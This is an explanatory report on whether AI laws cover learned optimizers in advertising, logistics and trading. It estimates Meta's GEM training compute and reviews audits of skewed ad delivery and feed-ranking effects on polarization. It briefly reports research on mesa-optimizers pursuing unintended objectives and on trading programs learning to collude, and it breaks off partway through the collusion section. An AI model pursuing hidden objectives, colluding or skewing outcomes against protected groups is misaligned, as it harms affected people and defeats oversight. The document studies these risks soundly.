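# Do AI laws cover powerful optimizers inside ordinary products? Legal definitions and the systems they leave out

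## What is a learned optimizer, and how can an AI law fail to cover it?

An AI law applies only to what it defines, which may be an "AI system", a "general-purpose model", a model whose training took more than a set amount of computation, or a listed use such as screening job applicants. Some of the largest trained models in commercial use do not fit neatly into these categories. They rank advertisements, route parcels or forecast prices on an exchange, and most people encounter them only as a feature of an ordinary product. Whether an AI law covers them depends partly on how they work and partly on the law's wording.

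A learned optimizer consists of a trained model and the system that acts on its outputs. Together they select actions to raise a measured objective, such as delivery speed, trading profit or conversions (the purchases, sign-ups and installs that advertisers pay for). The definition includes both because the model alone often only predicts. A network that estimates the chance of a click, for example, has no effect until other software uses the estimate to choose an ad.

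Machine-learning researchers usually use "learned optimizer" in a different sense, for an algorithm that trains other models. *VeLO* (2022) presents one, a small neural network that takes in gradients (measures of how changing each parameter would affect a model's error) and outputs adjustments to those parameters. Hand-designed formulas normally do this job. The network makes training faster but does not choose ads or routes.

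AI safety researchers use a similar name for another idea. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. By this definition, a training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches through possible settings of a network's weights, but a bottle cap isn't, even though it keeps water in the bottle. They warn that training may produce a network that runs its own search, which they call a mesa-optimizer, and that this search may pursue an objective nobody wrote down. An ad-ranking network may or may not contain a mesa-optimizer. The systems below count as learned optimizers either way, because engineers explicitly built the step from prediction to action around the model,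 as a sort, a solver or a trading rule.

### One decision in each of three systems

The first example is an advertising system, which has to fill an ad slot within milliseconds when someone opens an app. Retrieval software narrows the stock of ads to a candidate set, which can hold up to 16,000 ads per request in the system that *OmniPreRank* (2026) describes. Other models then score the candidates in stages. The early stages use less computation than the final stage and learn to reproduce the order it would give.

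Suppose the final stage estimates a 2% chance that this person clicks on a shoe shop's ad, a 5% chance that a click leads to a purchase, and a likely purchase of $80. A click is then worth $4 in expected sales, so bidding software might offer $1 for it. The ad's value for this slot is the click probability times the bid, or 2 cents. A rival bids $1.50 a click but has only a 1% click probability, so its ad is worth 1.5 cents and the shoe ad wins. Under the auction rule in *UGR* (2026), a paper on ranking in online shops, the winner pays the smallest bid that would have kept its place, here 75 cents a click. Where ads compete with unpaid listings for the same slots, the *UGR* system adds a weighted ad value to a separate score for what the shopper is likely to want.

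Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, runs a variant of this. Instagram tells users that the winning ad has the highest "total value score", which combines the bid, the estimated rate of the action the advertiser wants, and a quality score. The advertiser chooses that action from options such as app installs, link clicks and video views, according to Meta's *Bidding overview*. An advertiser who selects app installs reaches people more likely to install. A customer can therefore change part of the system's objective.

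The system then shows the ad, logs what the person did, and trains on the log. *A Unified Batch Online Learning Framework for Click Prediction* (2018) describes a simple version of this cycle, in which a model updated on one batch of data, perhaps four hours' or a day's worth, makes predictions for the next batch, and the outcomes feed the next update. Meta (2025) trains its large advertising model, GEM, continuously and transfers what it learns to hundreds of smaller models that face users. One method is distillation, which trains a smaller model to reproduce a larger one's outputs. The log is biased because it holds responses only to ads that earlier versions of the system selected. *UGR* warns that a model fitted directly to such records can mistake the effects of old bids for people's preferences.

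Amazon starts planning deliveries well before customers order. Every day it predicts what customers will want, where and when, for hundreds of millions of products, and places stock accordingly. Amazon Science's *Maximizing the efficiency of Amazon's own delivery networks* explains that optimization models use demand forecasts to plan staff, trucks and the share of each area's demand that each warehouse should meet. When orders arrive, other software chooses the warehouse, the box and the path. It makes some of these choices within a few hundred milliseconds, as a package nears the labelling machine. A slower process later reviews all the orders together and revises choices that no one has yet acted on.

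The assignment step is easiest to follow in food delivery. *Using ML and Optimization to Solve DoorDash's Dispatch Problem* (Weinstein, 2021) follows one order through the dispatch system of DoorDash, a US delivery company. The system lists couriers who are nearby or about to finish a job, along with other orders that could share the trip. Learned models estimate when the food will be ready, how long each leg will take (with a separate estimate for parking) and how likely each courier is to accept. A commercial solver then picks the best-scoring set of offers across the whole market at once, using a score that balances couriers' time against speed for the customer. It may hold an order back because a better-placed courier will soon be free. The solver is a standard mathematical tool that does not learn, but DoorDash continuously retrains the models that supply its estimates.

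In routing, the last step, the learned part can do more than forecast. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Order Dispatching and Routing for Last-Mile Pickup via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used reinforcement learning (trial and error against a reward) to train a network to put a courier's stops in order. Their assignment procedure runs this network in waves, for example every five minutes, to estimate how each possible assignment would change the route. They tested it on past data from the Chinese logistics company Cainiao and in simulation, so the paper shows how such a planner can work but doesn't establish what any company runs.

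*DeepFleet* (Amazon Robotics, 2025) describes models that predict how warehouse robots will move. Amazon Robotics evaluated them only on prediction, but intends them to be used later for routing and rescheduling. The published models are only predictors, but they would become part of a learned optimizer as soon as planning software began to act on their forecasts, without any change to the models themselves.

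In trading, predicting and acting are even more separate. *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, a study by the Dutch financial markets regulator (AFM) of high-frequency firms it surveyed in 2022, describes models that forecast a price, often moments ahead, from hundreds or thousands of numerical features of the order book (the list of outstanding offers to buy and sell). Hand-written code then acts on the forecast. In the regulator's simplest example, the program sends a buy order if the model forecasts a higher price one second from now.

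How much to trade is a separate decision. AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) places the choice of instrument, timing and size before the order is sent, and execution after it. A high-frequency program may send its order straight to the exchange, while an investor with a large order can use an execution algorithm designed to avoid paying the highest price. Firms regularly update the weights of their forecasting models, which can change how the whole program trades even if the trading code stays the same.

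With reinforcement learning, the model itself would choose among the available orders, replacing the hand-written middle step. AFM found no firm in its sample doing this in 2022, though most of the firms thought the technique promising. By April 2026, AFM was describing self-learning algorithms for forecasting and execution as something firms may deploy, but it noted that fully autonomous trading by AI agents was not widespread.

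### Four ways to fall outside a law

The simplest way an AI law can fail to cover a learned optimizer is if the system doesn't meet the law's definition of AI. This can depend on what a lawyer counts as part of "the system". AFM noticed that a trading firm might honestly answer "No" when asked whether it uses machine learning in its trading, but "Yes" when asked whether any machine-learning output sets a price or volatility figure inside its trading algorithms. Among the surveyed firms, 80 to 100% of algorithms trading shares and futures had a machine-learning component. If a definition applies only to the program placing the orders, that program may contain only hand-written rules, whereas the test in the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, is essentially whether a system infers its outputs from its inputs.

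A system can also meet a law's definition of AI without belonging to any class that carries duties. A law may define AI very broadly but regulate only a short list of uses, such as hiring or credit. Under such a law, software that decides which truck carries which parcel would count as AI but would not be subject to any duties.

A law can also fail to cover a system that never leaves the company that built it. Product laws typically apply when a maker sells or supplies something. Advertisers buy results from Meta and users see the ads, but neither receives a copy of GEM, and a trading firm has good reason to keep its forecasting model to itself. If a law applies only when a system is supplied to someone else, it does not cover these systems, however powerful they are. A law that also applies to a company's own use can cover them.

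Last, a law may cover the system but impose duties that don't address the risk. AFM points out that trading models optimized for the same market signals can reinforce one another and amplify a crash, even when each firm follows sound practice. Every firm could fully comply with a rule requiring it to document and explain its own model without reducing that danger.

These four findings are different and require different fixes, though public debate often groups them under the complaint that AI law "does not cover" some system. Widening the definition of AI does not help with an ad ranker that already meets it. If the law applies only to products that are sold or otherwise transferred, adding advertising to its list of regulated uses will not help. None of the four findings means that a system is unregulated, since securities, consumer or data protection law may apply whether or not the software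 counts as AI.

### What a definition should take in

Schuett (2023), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, calls a legal definition under-inclusive if it leaves out cases it should have included, and over-inclusive if it includes cases that need no regulation given the law's objective. Both judgments depend on the purpose of the particular law, so an omission is not always a mistake. Leaving out ad auctions does not make a statute under-inclusive if it is meant to stop chatbots from helping with weapons, but it might well do so if the statute is meant to protect people from manipulation by software.

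Schuett found existing definitions of AI highly over-inclusive and vague, since phrases about achieving goals or influencing an environment also cover game-playing programs. He found some definitions under-inclusive too. He advised defining a law's scope by the sources of risk, namely certain techniques, applications and capabilities, instead of by the term "AI". The learned optimizers above are hard to cover without making a definition over-inclusive, because one broad enough to include a one-second price forecast that feeds a hand-written rule will also include much ordinary business software.

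Legislators can define what an AI law covers in several ways, and one law can combine them. Use-based scoping is based on what the system is used for, and compute-based scoping on how much computation went into training the model. Capability-based scoping is based on what the system can do, whatever its maker intended. Entity-based scoping is based on which company makes the system, for instance by the company's size or research spending.

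Compute-based scoping needs a unit, and the unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, meaning a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. (The similar-looking FLOP/s measures the speed of a chip.) Training compute is the total number of these steps that go into training a model, and a compute threshold is an amount above which a law applies or presumes that it applies. For a dense transformer, the network design behind many language models, a standard estimate is

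training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the small units of text or other data, that the model processes in training. The 6 comes from counting. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs roughly twice as much, another 4. A model with 10 billion parameters that trains on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

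"Dense" means that every parameter works on every token, which is not true of large advertising models. Most of their parameters are in embedding tables, which hold a row of numbers for each user, ad or product, and each training example uses only a few rows. Meta (2026) reports that GEM has trillions of these sparse parameters and only billions of dense ones, so using the total in the formula could overstate the compute by a factor of around a thousand. D is also hard to determine, because a model in continuous training has no last token and D keeps growing for as long as the model is in service. Estimating compute from the hardware avoids the first problem. The estimate is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, the running time, and the share of peak speed that the training run achieves, which Meta puts at 20 to 25% for GEM. A regulator would still have to decide which stretch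 of training counts as the making of one model.

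## How large and how capable are the optimizers in advertising, logistics and trading?

Meta has not published how much compute it used to train GEM, its large advertising model, but its engineers have described the hardware in enough detail for a rough estimate. Other companies' disclosures are less complete. LinkedIn and the Chinese video company Kuaishou have published technical details and commercial results for much smaller ranking models. Amazon has published the sizes of its warehouse models, but the only performance results it gives are prediction errors. Trading firms mostly advertise how many chips they have.

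### Estimating GEM's training compute

Meta describes GEM as the industry's largest foundation model for recommendation, a large model that other models build on. It trains on how people respond to ads and what they do with ordinary posts. According to Meta's 2026 post, training runs on "several thousand" GPUs, the processors that do most AI training. In the twelve months before that post, total training FLOP rose fourfold, and utilization, the share of peak speed achieved, doubled to 20–25%. An earlier overhaul had raised effective training compute 23-fold. Most of that increase came from using 16 times as many GPUs, while utilization rose 1.43-fold.

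An estimate from these figures needs four assumptions:

- **Number of GPUs:** 4,000, as one reading of "several thousand".
- **Peak speed:** 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, the rated speed of Nvidia's B200 chip in 16-bit arithmetic. Meta says only that GEM uses the latest generation. The B200 is an inference from a post by PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning project, which describes software for GEM and tests it on B200s in Meta's clusters.
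- **Utilization:** 22.5%, the midpoint of Meta's range.
- **Allocation:** every GPU works on one model without a break.

Multiplying the first three gives the cluster's working speed:

4,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.225 ≈ 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s

That is about 1.75 × 10²³ FLOP a day. At this rate GEM would pass 10²³ FLOP in about 14 hours, 10²⁵ in about 57 days and 10²⁶ in about 19 months. EU and US rules on AI models use these three amounts as thresholds.

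Meta discloses neither the exact number of GPUs nor the length of training, and the total is proportional to both. With the other assumptions unchanged, it comes to:

| GPUs | 1 day | 30 days | 90 days | 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 8.7 × 10²² | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 4,000 | 1.7 × 10²³ | 5.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 6.4 × 10²⁵ |
| 8,000 | 3.5 × 10²³ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |

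GEM is trained continuously, so its total training compute also depends on how much of that training is counted. Suppose the initial run takes a month on 4,000 GPUs and the updates then use the same cluster for the rest of the year. The first month alone would take about half of 10²⁵ FLOP, and the whole year more than 6 × 10²⁵. The updates may need far fewer chips than the initial run, but Meta gives no figures for either.

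The assumed chip speed could also be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. In the PyTorch tests, which capped each B200's power at 750 watts, the fastest routine reached 1.145 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. According to the post, this is about 97% utilization of the chip's matrix-multiplication units, which suggests a usable peak near 1.2 × 10¹⁵, roughly half the rated speed. If Meta measures its 20–25% utilization against this lower peak, 4,000 GPUs would need about 107 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 57. But GEM does some of its arithmetic in 8-bit precision, for which the chip's peak speed is twice as high. If Meta measures utilization against the 8-bit peak, the GPUs would need only about 29 days.

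A second route starts from the model instead of the hardware. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Kunlun*, describe a recommender architecture that Meta has deployed in its main advertising models, and the PyTorch post names GEM as one of them. Their full experimental model takes 154.9 billion FLOP to make a prediction for one training example. Their dataset holds more than 70 billion examples, and each experiment makes a single pass through its data. Adjusting the parameters brings the cost to about three times that, so a run on the whole dataset would take

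3 × 1.549 × 10¹¹ × 7 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 3 × 10²² FLOP

The 4,000-GPU cluster would finish this in about four and a half hours, so this is a research experiment by Meta's standards. The production model may be larger or train on far more data.

Still, the second route casts some doubt on the higher totals in the table. If GEM used as much compute per example as the Kunlun model, the assumed cluster would process about 375 billion examples a day, and GEM would need more than 21 trillion to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta reports "billions" of interactions between users and ads each day. At ten billion a day, collecting 21 trillion examples would take almost six years. So if GEM has used 10²⁵ FLOP, it probably uses much more compute per example than the Kunlun model, or trains on many more kinds of records than ad interactions. Alternatively, the cluster may spend much of its time on other work, in which case multiplying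 its speed by elapsed time overstates GEM's compute.

GEM's training compute probably exceeds 10²³ operations, since that would take only about three times the Kunlun dataset at the same compute per example. It may also have passed 10²⁵, but Meta has published nothing that establishes this. Reaching 10²⁶ would require either a much larger cluster than "several thousand" suggests or well over a year of training that all counts towards one model. Another fourfold increase in a year would make each of these totals easier to reach.

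### What Meta gets for the compute

GEM is too slow and expensive to score every ad, so its value depends on how much it improves the smaller models that do. Meta transfers what GEM has learned to the major models directly. For the others, Meta transfers it first to intermediate models for particular products, and from those to the models that face users. Because GEM's predictions can be out of date by the time a smaller model trains on them, a separate component corrects them using the latest recorded outcomes. Meta says the combined methods are twice as effective as standard distillation.

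Meta credits GEM with 5% more ad conversions on Instagram and 3% more on Facebook Feed in the second quarter of 2025. Meta does not describe the comparison behind these figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the gain came from GEM's size and how much from better methods of transferring what it learns to Meta's other ad models.

*LLaTTE* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes another Meta model in more detail. This model ranks ads, and it has time to read only about 400 recent events of each kind from a person's history. A much larger model therefore runs in the background. When someone does something valuable, such as making a purchase, the larger model reads a longer history and stores a summary of 2,048 numbers for the ranking model to look up later. The larger model uses more than 45 times as much computation on the history as the ranking model does, without measurably slowing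 down the ads.

In live tests, the combination raised conversions on Facebook Feed and Reels by 4.3%, which Xiong and colleagues value at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They do not state the deployed model's training compute. They ran experiments on 30 billion examples with 128 GPUs, and some of the larger configurations used about 12 billion FLOP per example. If that figure covers only the prediction step, a training run of that size takes roughly 10²¹ FLOP, a hundredth of 10²³.

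Meta has also enlarged the models that respond to users directly. Its Adaptive Ranking Model has about a trillion parameters and returns a result in roughly a tenth of a second, partly because it processes a person's history once per request instead of once per candidate ad. Meta reports that after the launch in late 2025, conversions rose by 3% and the click-through rate by 5% among the Instagram users it targeted. These gains cannot simply be added to GEM's or LLaTTE's, because each was measured against a different predecessor, among different users and over a different period.

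The scaling results help explain why Meta keeps spending. Hou and colleagues measure "normalized entropy", which is the model's prediction error divided by the error of someone who knows only the average click rate. They find that it falls with compute C according to

NE(C) = NE₀ − η × log(C / C₀)

where NE₀ is the error at a baseline amount of compute C₀, and η measures how fast the error falls. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore buys the same absolute improvement, at ten times the previous cost. That sounds like a poor bargain, but small improvements are worth a lot in this business. Xiong and colleagues consider a 0.02% reduction in normalized entropy enough to affect revenue measurably, and their 4.3% gain in conversions came from a reduction of only about 0.25%.

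### Small models with comparable gains

LinkedIn's feed ranker is far smaller than GEM. In *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking*, Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) varied the model's depth, embedding size and the length of the history it reads, in experiments that used about 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ training FLOP. The cluster assumed for GEM would do 10¹⁹ FLOP in about five seconds.

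LinkedIn's feed-ranking model also improved with more compute. Every tenfold increase added about 0.0093 to its AUC, a score for how reliably it ranks posts that hold a member's attention above posts that don't, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The deployed model replaced most of LinkedIn's previous feed ranking, on a network with 1.2 billion members. In A/B tests, which give the old and new systems to different groups of users at the same time, the new model raised time spent by 2.10% and the number of likes, comments and reshares by 3.52%.

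Hertel and colleagues do not give the deployed model's total compute, and the range from their experiments should not be used as an estimate of it. They do say its initial training uses 16 Nvidia H200 GPUs. Each is rated at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so a month of training on all 16 at full speed, which no real run achieves, would take about 4 × 10²² FLOP. The initial run therefore almost certainly takes less than 10²³ FLOP.

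Kuaishou tested the effect of size more directly by running four sizes of the same advertising model on live traffic. The model generates a short code for each ad it recommends, one piece at a time, much as a language model generates text. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version with 30 million parameters raised ad revenue by 2.13% over the company's older system, and one with 320 million raised it by 4.43%. Kuaishou deployed a version with 160 million parameters in an advertising system that serves more than 400 million users.

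A more thorough search also raised revenue. The system keeps a set of partial candidates while writing a code, and keeping more of them makes the search more thorough. With the model fixed at 0.16 billion parameters, increasing the number of candidates from 128 to 1,024 raised the revenue gain from 2.33% to 4.21%. This improvement is almost as large as the one from making the model ten times bigger, and it requires no extra training compute because the search happens when the system is in use.

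Changing what a learned optimizer is trained to maximize can affect revenue about as much as a large change in its size. Xue and colleagues started with a model trained to reproduce users' past choices, which raised revenue by 1.92%. The gain rose to 4.01% after they gave more weight to valuable users and to actions such as purchases, and added reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for ranking ads by expected revenue.

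Both small models use the output of larger ones. Kuaishou builds its ad codes with a fine-tuned vision-language model of 7 billion parameters, and LinkedIn's ranker uses summaries of members' profiles from a language model of 0.6 billion. The ranking models' totals leave out the compute that went into these larger models. Including it could make the totals much higher, particularly for Kuaishou.

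Even so, compute is a poor guide to commercial effect across companies. Within each company, larger models did better, and Kuaishou's revenue was still rising at the largest size it tested. But a 4.43% rise in revenue at Kuaishou and a 5% rise in conversions at Instagram came from models that differ enormously in size. A model can therefore have a substantial effect on a very large business with far less training compute than GEM used. The percentages don't show which model is more capable, because they measure different things and each depends on how good the previous system was.

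### Amazon's warehouse models

The warehouse models in *DeepFleet* are also small. Amazon trained four designs, with 13 million, 97 million, 840 million and 900 million parameters, on records of robots moving around its warehouses. It then tested each model's 60-second forecasts of robot movement on seven warehouse floors, using a week of data kept out of training.

The model with 97 million parameters, which uses only each robot's surroundings, did best on most measures. Its predicted paths were off by an average of 8.7 metres, and its estimate of the share of time that robots lost to congestion was off by 3.4%. For the largest model, which processes the whole floor as an image, those errors were 25 metres and 187%. Even the smallest model predicted positions better than the two largest. The designs had different amounts of training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of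 size, but it does show that parameter count alone is a poor guide to how well such a model works.

Amazon also trained its smallest design at a range of sizes to work out how large it could usefully be. The trend suggests that a version with about a billion parameters should train on 6.6 million recorded episodes of floor activity, using about 10²² FLOP. *DeepFleet* describes this as a few weeks' work for a small cluster, while the cluster assumed for GEM would need less than an hour and a half.

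Amazon tested the models only on prediction, so this section has no figures for gains in logistics, such as shorter robot journeys or more packages per hour, to compare with the revenue and conversion figures from advertising. With hundreds of thousands of robots in service, even a small improvement could be worth a lot.

### Trading firms' hardware

Trading firms disclose their hardware and contracts but very little about their models. XTX Markets, an algorithmic trading firm with 300 employees, says it has more than 25,000 GPUs in its research cluster. It uses machine learning to forecast the prices of over 53,000 financial instruments and trades about $250 billion a day.

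Jane Street, another large electronic trading firm, mentions "tens of thousands" of high-end GPUs in a job advertisement, according to eFinancialCareers' *Jane Street's AI jobs have more going for them than $300k salaries*. In April 2026 it committed about $6 billion to renting computing power from the cloud company CoreWeave and invested another $1 billion in CoreWeave's shares, according to CoreWeave (2026). In August its rival Hudson River Trading signed a multi-year deal with CoreWeave, worth billions of dollars, for trading research and model development, according to CoreWeave's *Hudson River Trading to Build Next-Gen Research Platform* (2026). Both contracts are commitments to future spending, so they don't show how much computing either firm has used so far.

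XTX's cluster has several times as many GPUs as the estimate for GEM assumes, but that does not show how large any one of its models is. XTX does not say which chips it has or how it divides them up. If each chip had a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and achieved 30% of it, all 25,000 working on one model would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 15 days. If the firm split them evenly among a thousand experiments, each would take about five months to reach 10²³ FLOP. A firm that forecasts tens of thousands of instruments and constantly tests ideas has good reason to run many jobs at once, though it could also train a few very large models on data from all its markets.

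High-frequency trading firms need models that run fast, because a forecast of the price one second from now is worthless if it takes two seconds to compute. This favours small models for live trading, but a firm could still train a large model in research and distil it into a faster one, as Meta does with GEM.

The published figures also do not show how much the models contribute to trading results. XTX trades $250 billion each day, but much of that trading might continue with simpler forecasts. None of the three firms has published anything like an A/B test. Jane Street's $6 billion commitment suggests that it expects a large return from computing, but that return could come from one very large model or from thousands of small ones.

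## What harm can these optimizers do?

The gains in revenue and conversions at Meta and Kuaishou show that learned optimizers can change what people do. A gap in AI law matters more if these optimizers also do harm, and the evidence of harm varies by industry. Researchers have bought real ads on Facebook and recorded who received them, and several large experiments have altered people's social media feeds. The main result on trading comes from a simulation, and the closest field evidence is about petrol prices. None of these studies concerns warehouses or delivery routes.

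### Job and housing ads with unequal audiences

An advertiser can target a mixed audience and still have its ad shown mostly to people of one race or gender. For *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) ran hundreds of Facebook ads. They used identical targeting for their job ads and told Facebook to maximize clicks. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for jobs at taxi companies. Audiences for the housing ads also varied, from about 51% to over 72% Black.

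Part of the skew came from prices. The audience for identical ads was over 55% men on a very low budget and under 45% men on a high one, as one would expect if women cost more to reach. Facebook's predictions also contributed. The researchers put pictures into ads at more than 98% transparency, so that people saw a white square but software could read the image. Facebook still showed the ads to different audiences depending on whether the hidden picture was stereotypically male or female. Viewers' reactions cannot explain that difference, so Facebook had probably classified the images automatically and predicted who would respond.

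A platform could defend some of this skew by arguing that it showed each job to the people qualified for it, which US law allows. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, tested that defence with pairs of jobs that need similar qualifications but have different workforces. For example, Domino's pizza delivery drivers are mostly men, while Instacart grocery delivery drivers are mostly women. Facebook still skewed who saw the ads by gender in a way that qualifications could not justify. The same method detected no skew on LinkedIn, so the problem may be avoidable, though a small set of test ads can miss a small effect.

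Government agencies and rights bodies have since acted on such evidence. In 2022, the Justice Department sued Meta, alleging that its housing ad system discriminated by race, sex and other protected characteristics. Meta settled, so the court did not decide whether the allegations were true. The company paid $115,054, the maximum civil penalty at the time, and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS) to correct disparities in who sees housing ads. Court oversight was to run until June 27, 2026, according to the Justice Department's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms*.

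Two European rights bodies have found that Meta's algorithm discriminated by sex. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that Facebook reinforced stereotypes by showing ads for "typically female professions" mainly to women. The institute held that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm, as Dotto reported in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. In October 2025, France's Defender of Rights found indirect sex discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral practice puts one sex at a disadvantage. Meta rejected the French ruling, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

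In a US lawsuit, the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, alleges that Meta steers ads for for-profit colleges disproportionately to Black users and ads for public and nonprofit colleges to white users. A court in Washington, DC refused to dismiss the case in July 2025, but the allegations remain unproven (Washington Lawyers' Committee, counsel for the plaintiff, *ERC Wins Motion to Dismiss Lawsuit Challenging Meta for Discrimination in Advertising*). According to Brookings, a US think tank, Princeton researchers had found the same pattern even when the advertiser chose neutral targeting.

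### Can the platform correct it?

The VRS raises or lowers an advertiser's bids while the ad is running. It compares each group's share of the ad's impressions (the times the ad appears on someone's screen) with that group's share of all recent ad impressions among people eligible to see it. The settlement measures the difference as

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

where the sum runs over the groups. If men and women each have an eligible share of 50% but receive 40% and 60%, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. For housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, Meta had to keep the variance by gender below 10% on 91.7% of ads, and the variance by estimated race below 10% on 81%.

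Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran 36 paired tests with six ads. In each pair, one copy of the ad carried the housing label, which turns on the VRS, and the other did not. In all 18 tests that measured variance by race, it was above 10% without the VRS and below 10% with it. The researchers had no access to Meta's figures for the eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the VRS ads, which probably makes the system look somewhat more effective than it is.

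Meta also applies the VRS voluntarily to job and credit ads, for which the settlement set no targets, but the VRS changed their delivery much less. A hair-product ad reached an audience that was 60–65% Black without the VRS, 55–60% Black with a job or credit label, and 43–44% Black with the housing label. This comparison uses only one ad, repeated on three audiences, but it suggests that Meta corrected delivery far more where it had a legal duty to do so.

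The correction also made advertising less effective. On average, ads under the VRS reached 9.8% fewer people, and reaching each person cost 12% more. In four of six tests with the hair-product ad, both groups being compared saw it less often. Imana and colleagues reached more people at lower cost by splitting the budget equally among demographic groups and running a separate campaign for each. Much of the loss therefore came from how Meta designed the VRS.

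The objective the advertiser chooses can also matter. For *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) worked with a US state agency that advertised support for small businesses on Google Search. Over 31 weeks, the campaign that maximized clicks delivered 55% of its impressions to men, counting only users whose gender Google had inferred. An otherwise identical campaign that maximized conversions delivered 48.6% to men, with no consistent skew from week to week. Men clicked more often, while women were slightly more likely to go on to use the site's resources. Corpus and Koenecke could not establish the cause from outside Google, but in this case the agency could change the balance between men and women by changing the objective, without mentioning gender. The skew was far milder than in the worst cases on Facebook.

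All these audits measure who saw an ad. They do not track who missed a job or a home because they didn't see one, so nobody can use them to calculate those losses. But the evidence that ads are shown unequally is strong, and the Dutch finding of discrimination concerned the display of job ads itself.

### What ranking does to political feeling

Feed-ranking systems commonly predict whether someone will engage with a post, and people sometimes engage with posts they would rather not have seen. Milli, Carroll and colleagues examined this on Twitter (now X) in February 2023 in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated the tweets in random order.

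The tweets that Twitter's ranking selected expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much the ratings normally vary), and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. They also left readers feeling worse about the other side, by 0.17. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking chose for them. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the tweets by what users said they valued, anger and hostility fell, but people might then have seen more posts they already agreed with.

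This design separates the effect of ranking from the effect of whom users choose to follow. But it measures only immediate reactions to single tweets, so it cannot show lasting changes in anyone's views.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that changed what people saw on X. Affective polarization is hostility towards supporters of the opposing party. In the experiment, which the journal Science published in 2025, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model scored political posts for features such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. For a week, the extension moved high-scoring posts down for some users and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds.

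Afterwards, the users who saw fewer such posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder than theirs did. Piccardi and colleagues say each change is about as large as three years of the long-term rise in US partisan animosity. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals from about 0.2 degrees to more than 4. The changes in anger and sadness that users reported while scrolling were no longer detectable in the survey after the experiment.

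Experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election had found much less. Academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one. This considerably changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes. Another experiment reduced people's exposure to like-minded sources and also had no measurable effect on either.

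In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) suggest that switching a ranking system off may not undo its effects. They randomly assigned US users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023, and 4,965 completed the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. These users also became 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

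The likely reason is that the ranked feed led people to follow new accounts, particularly those of conservative activists, and they kept following them after the ranking was removed. Whether something similar happens on Facebook is conjecture, but if it does, the 2020 experiments came too late to detect it, because their participants had already used a ranked feed for years. The finding on X depends on about 1,200 people who had opted out of the platform's default feed and may not react as other users do.

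Piccardi's result shows that moving a large amount of hostile content up or down a feed can change how people feel about the other party. It is limited as evidence about X, because Gauthier and colleagues found that switching between X's ranked and chronological feeds, in either direction, had no measurable effect on affective polarization. A shift towards conservative opinions is a concern because a company's ranking software can move political opinion without users having asked for it or noticing, not because the shift is a harm in itself.

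### Trading programs that learn not to compete

In trading, a learned optimizer could do harm by succeeding at making a profit, if several firms' programs learn to stop competing with one another. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies this possibility in a simulated market where several traders know an asset's true value and other investors do not. If the informed traders all trade heavily, the price moves quickly towards that value and their profits shrink. They would earn more together by trading cautiously, but each could gain at the others' expense by trading more, so ordinary competition should push them all to trade heavily.

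The simulated traders use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps an estimate of how profitable each action is in each situation, and updates it after every trade:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (latest profit + discounted value of what comes next)

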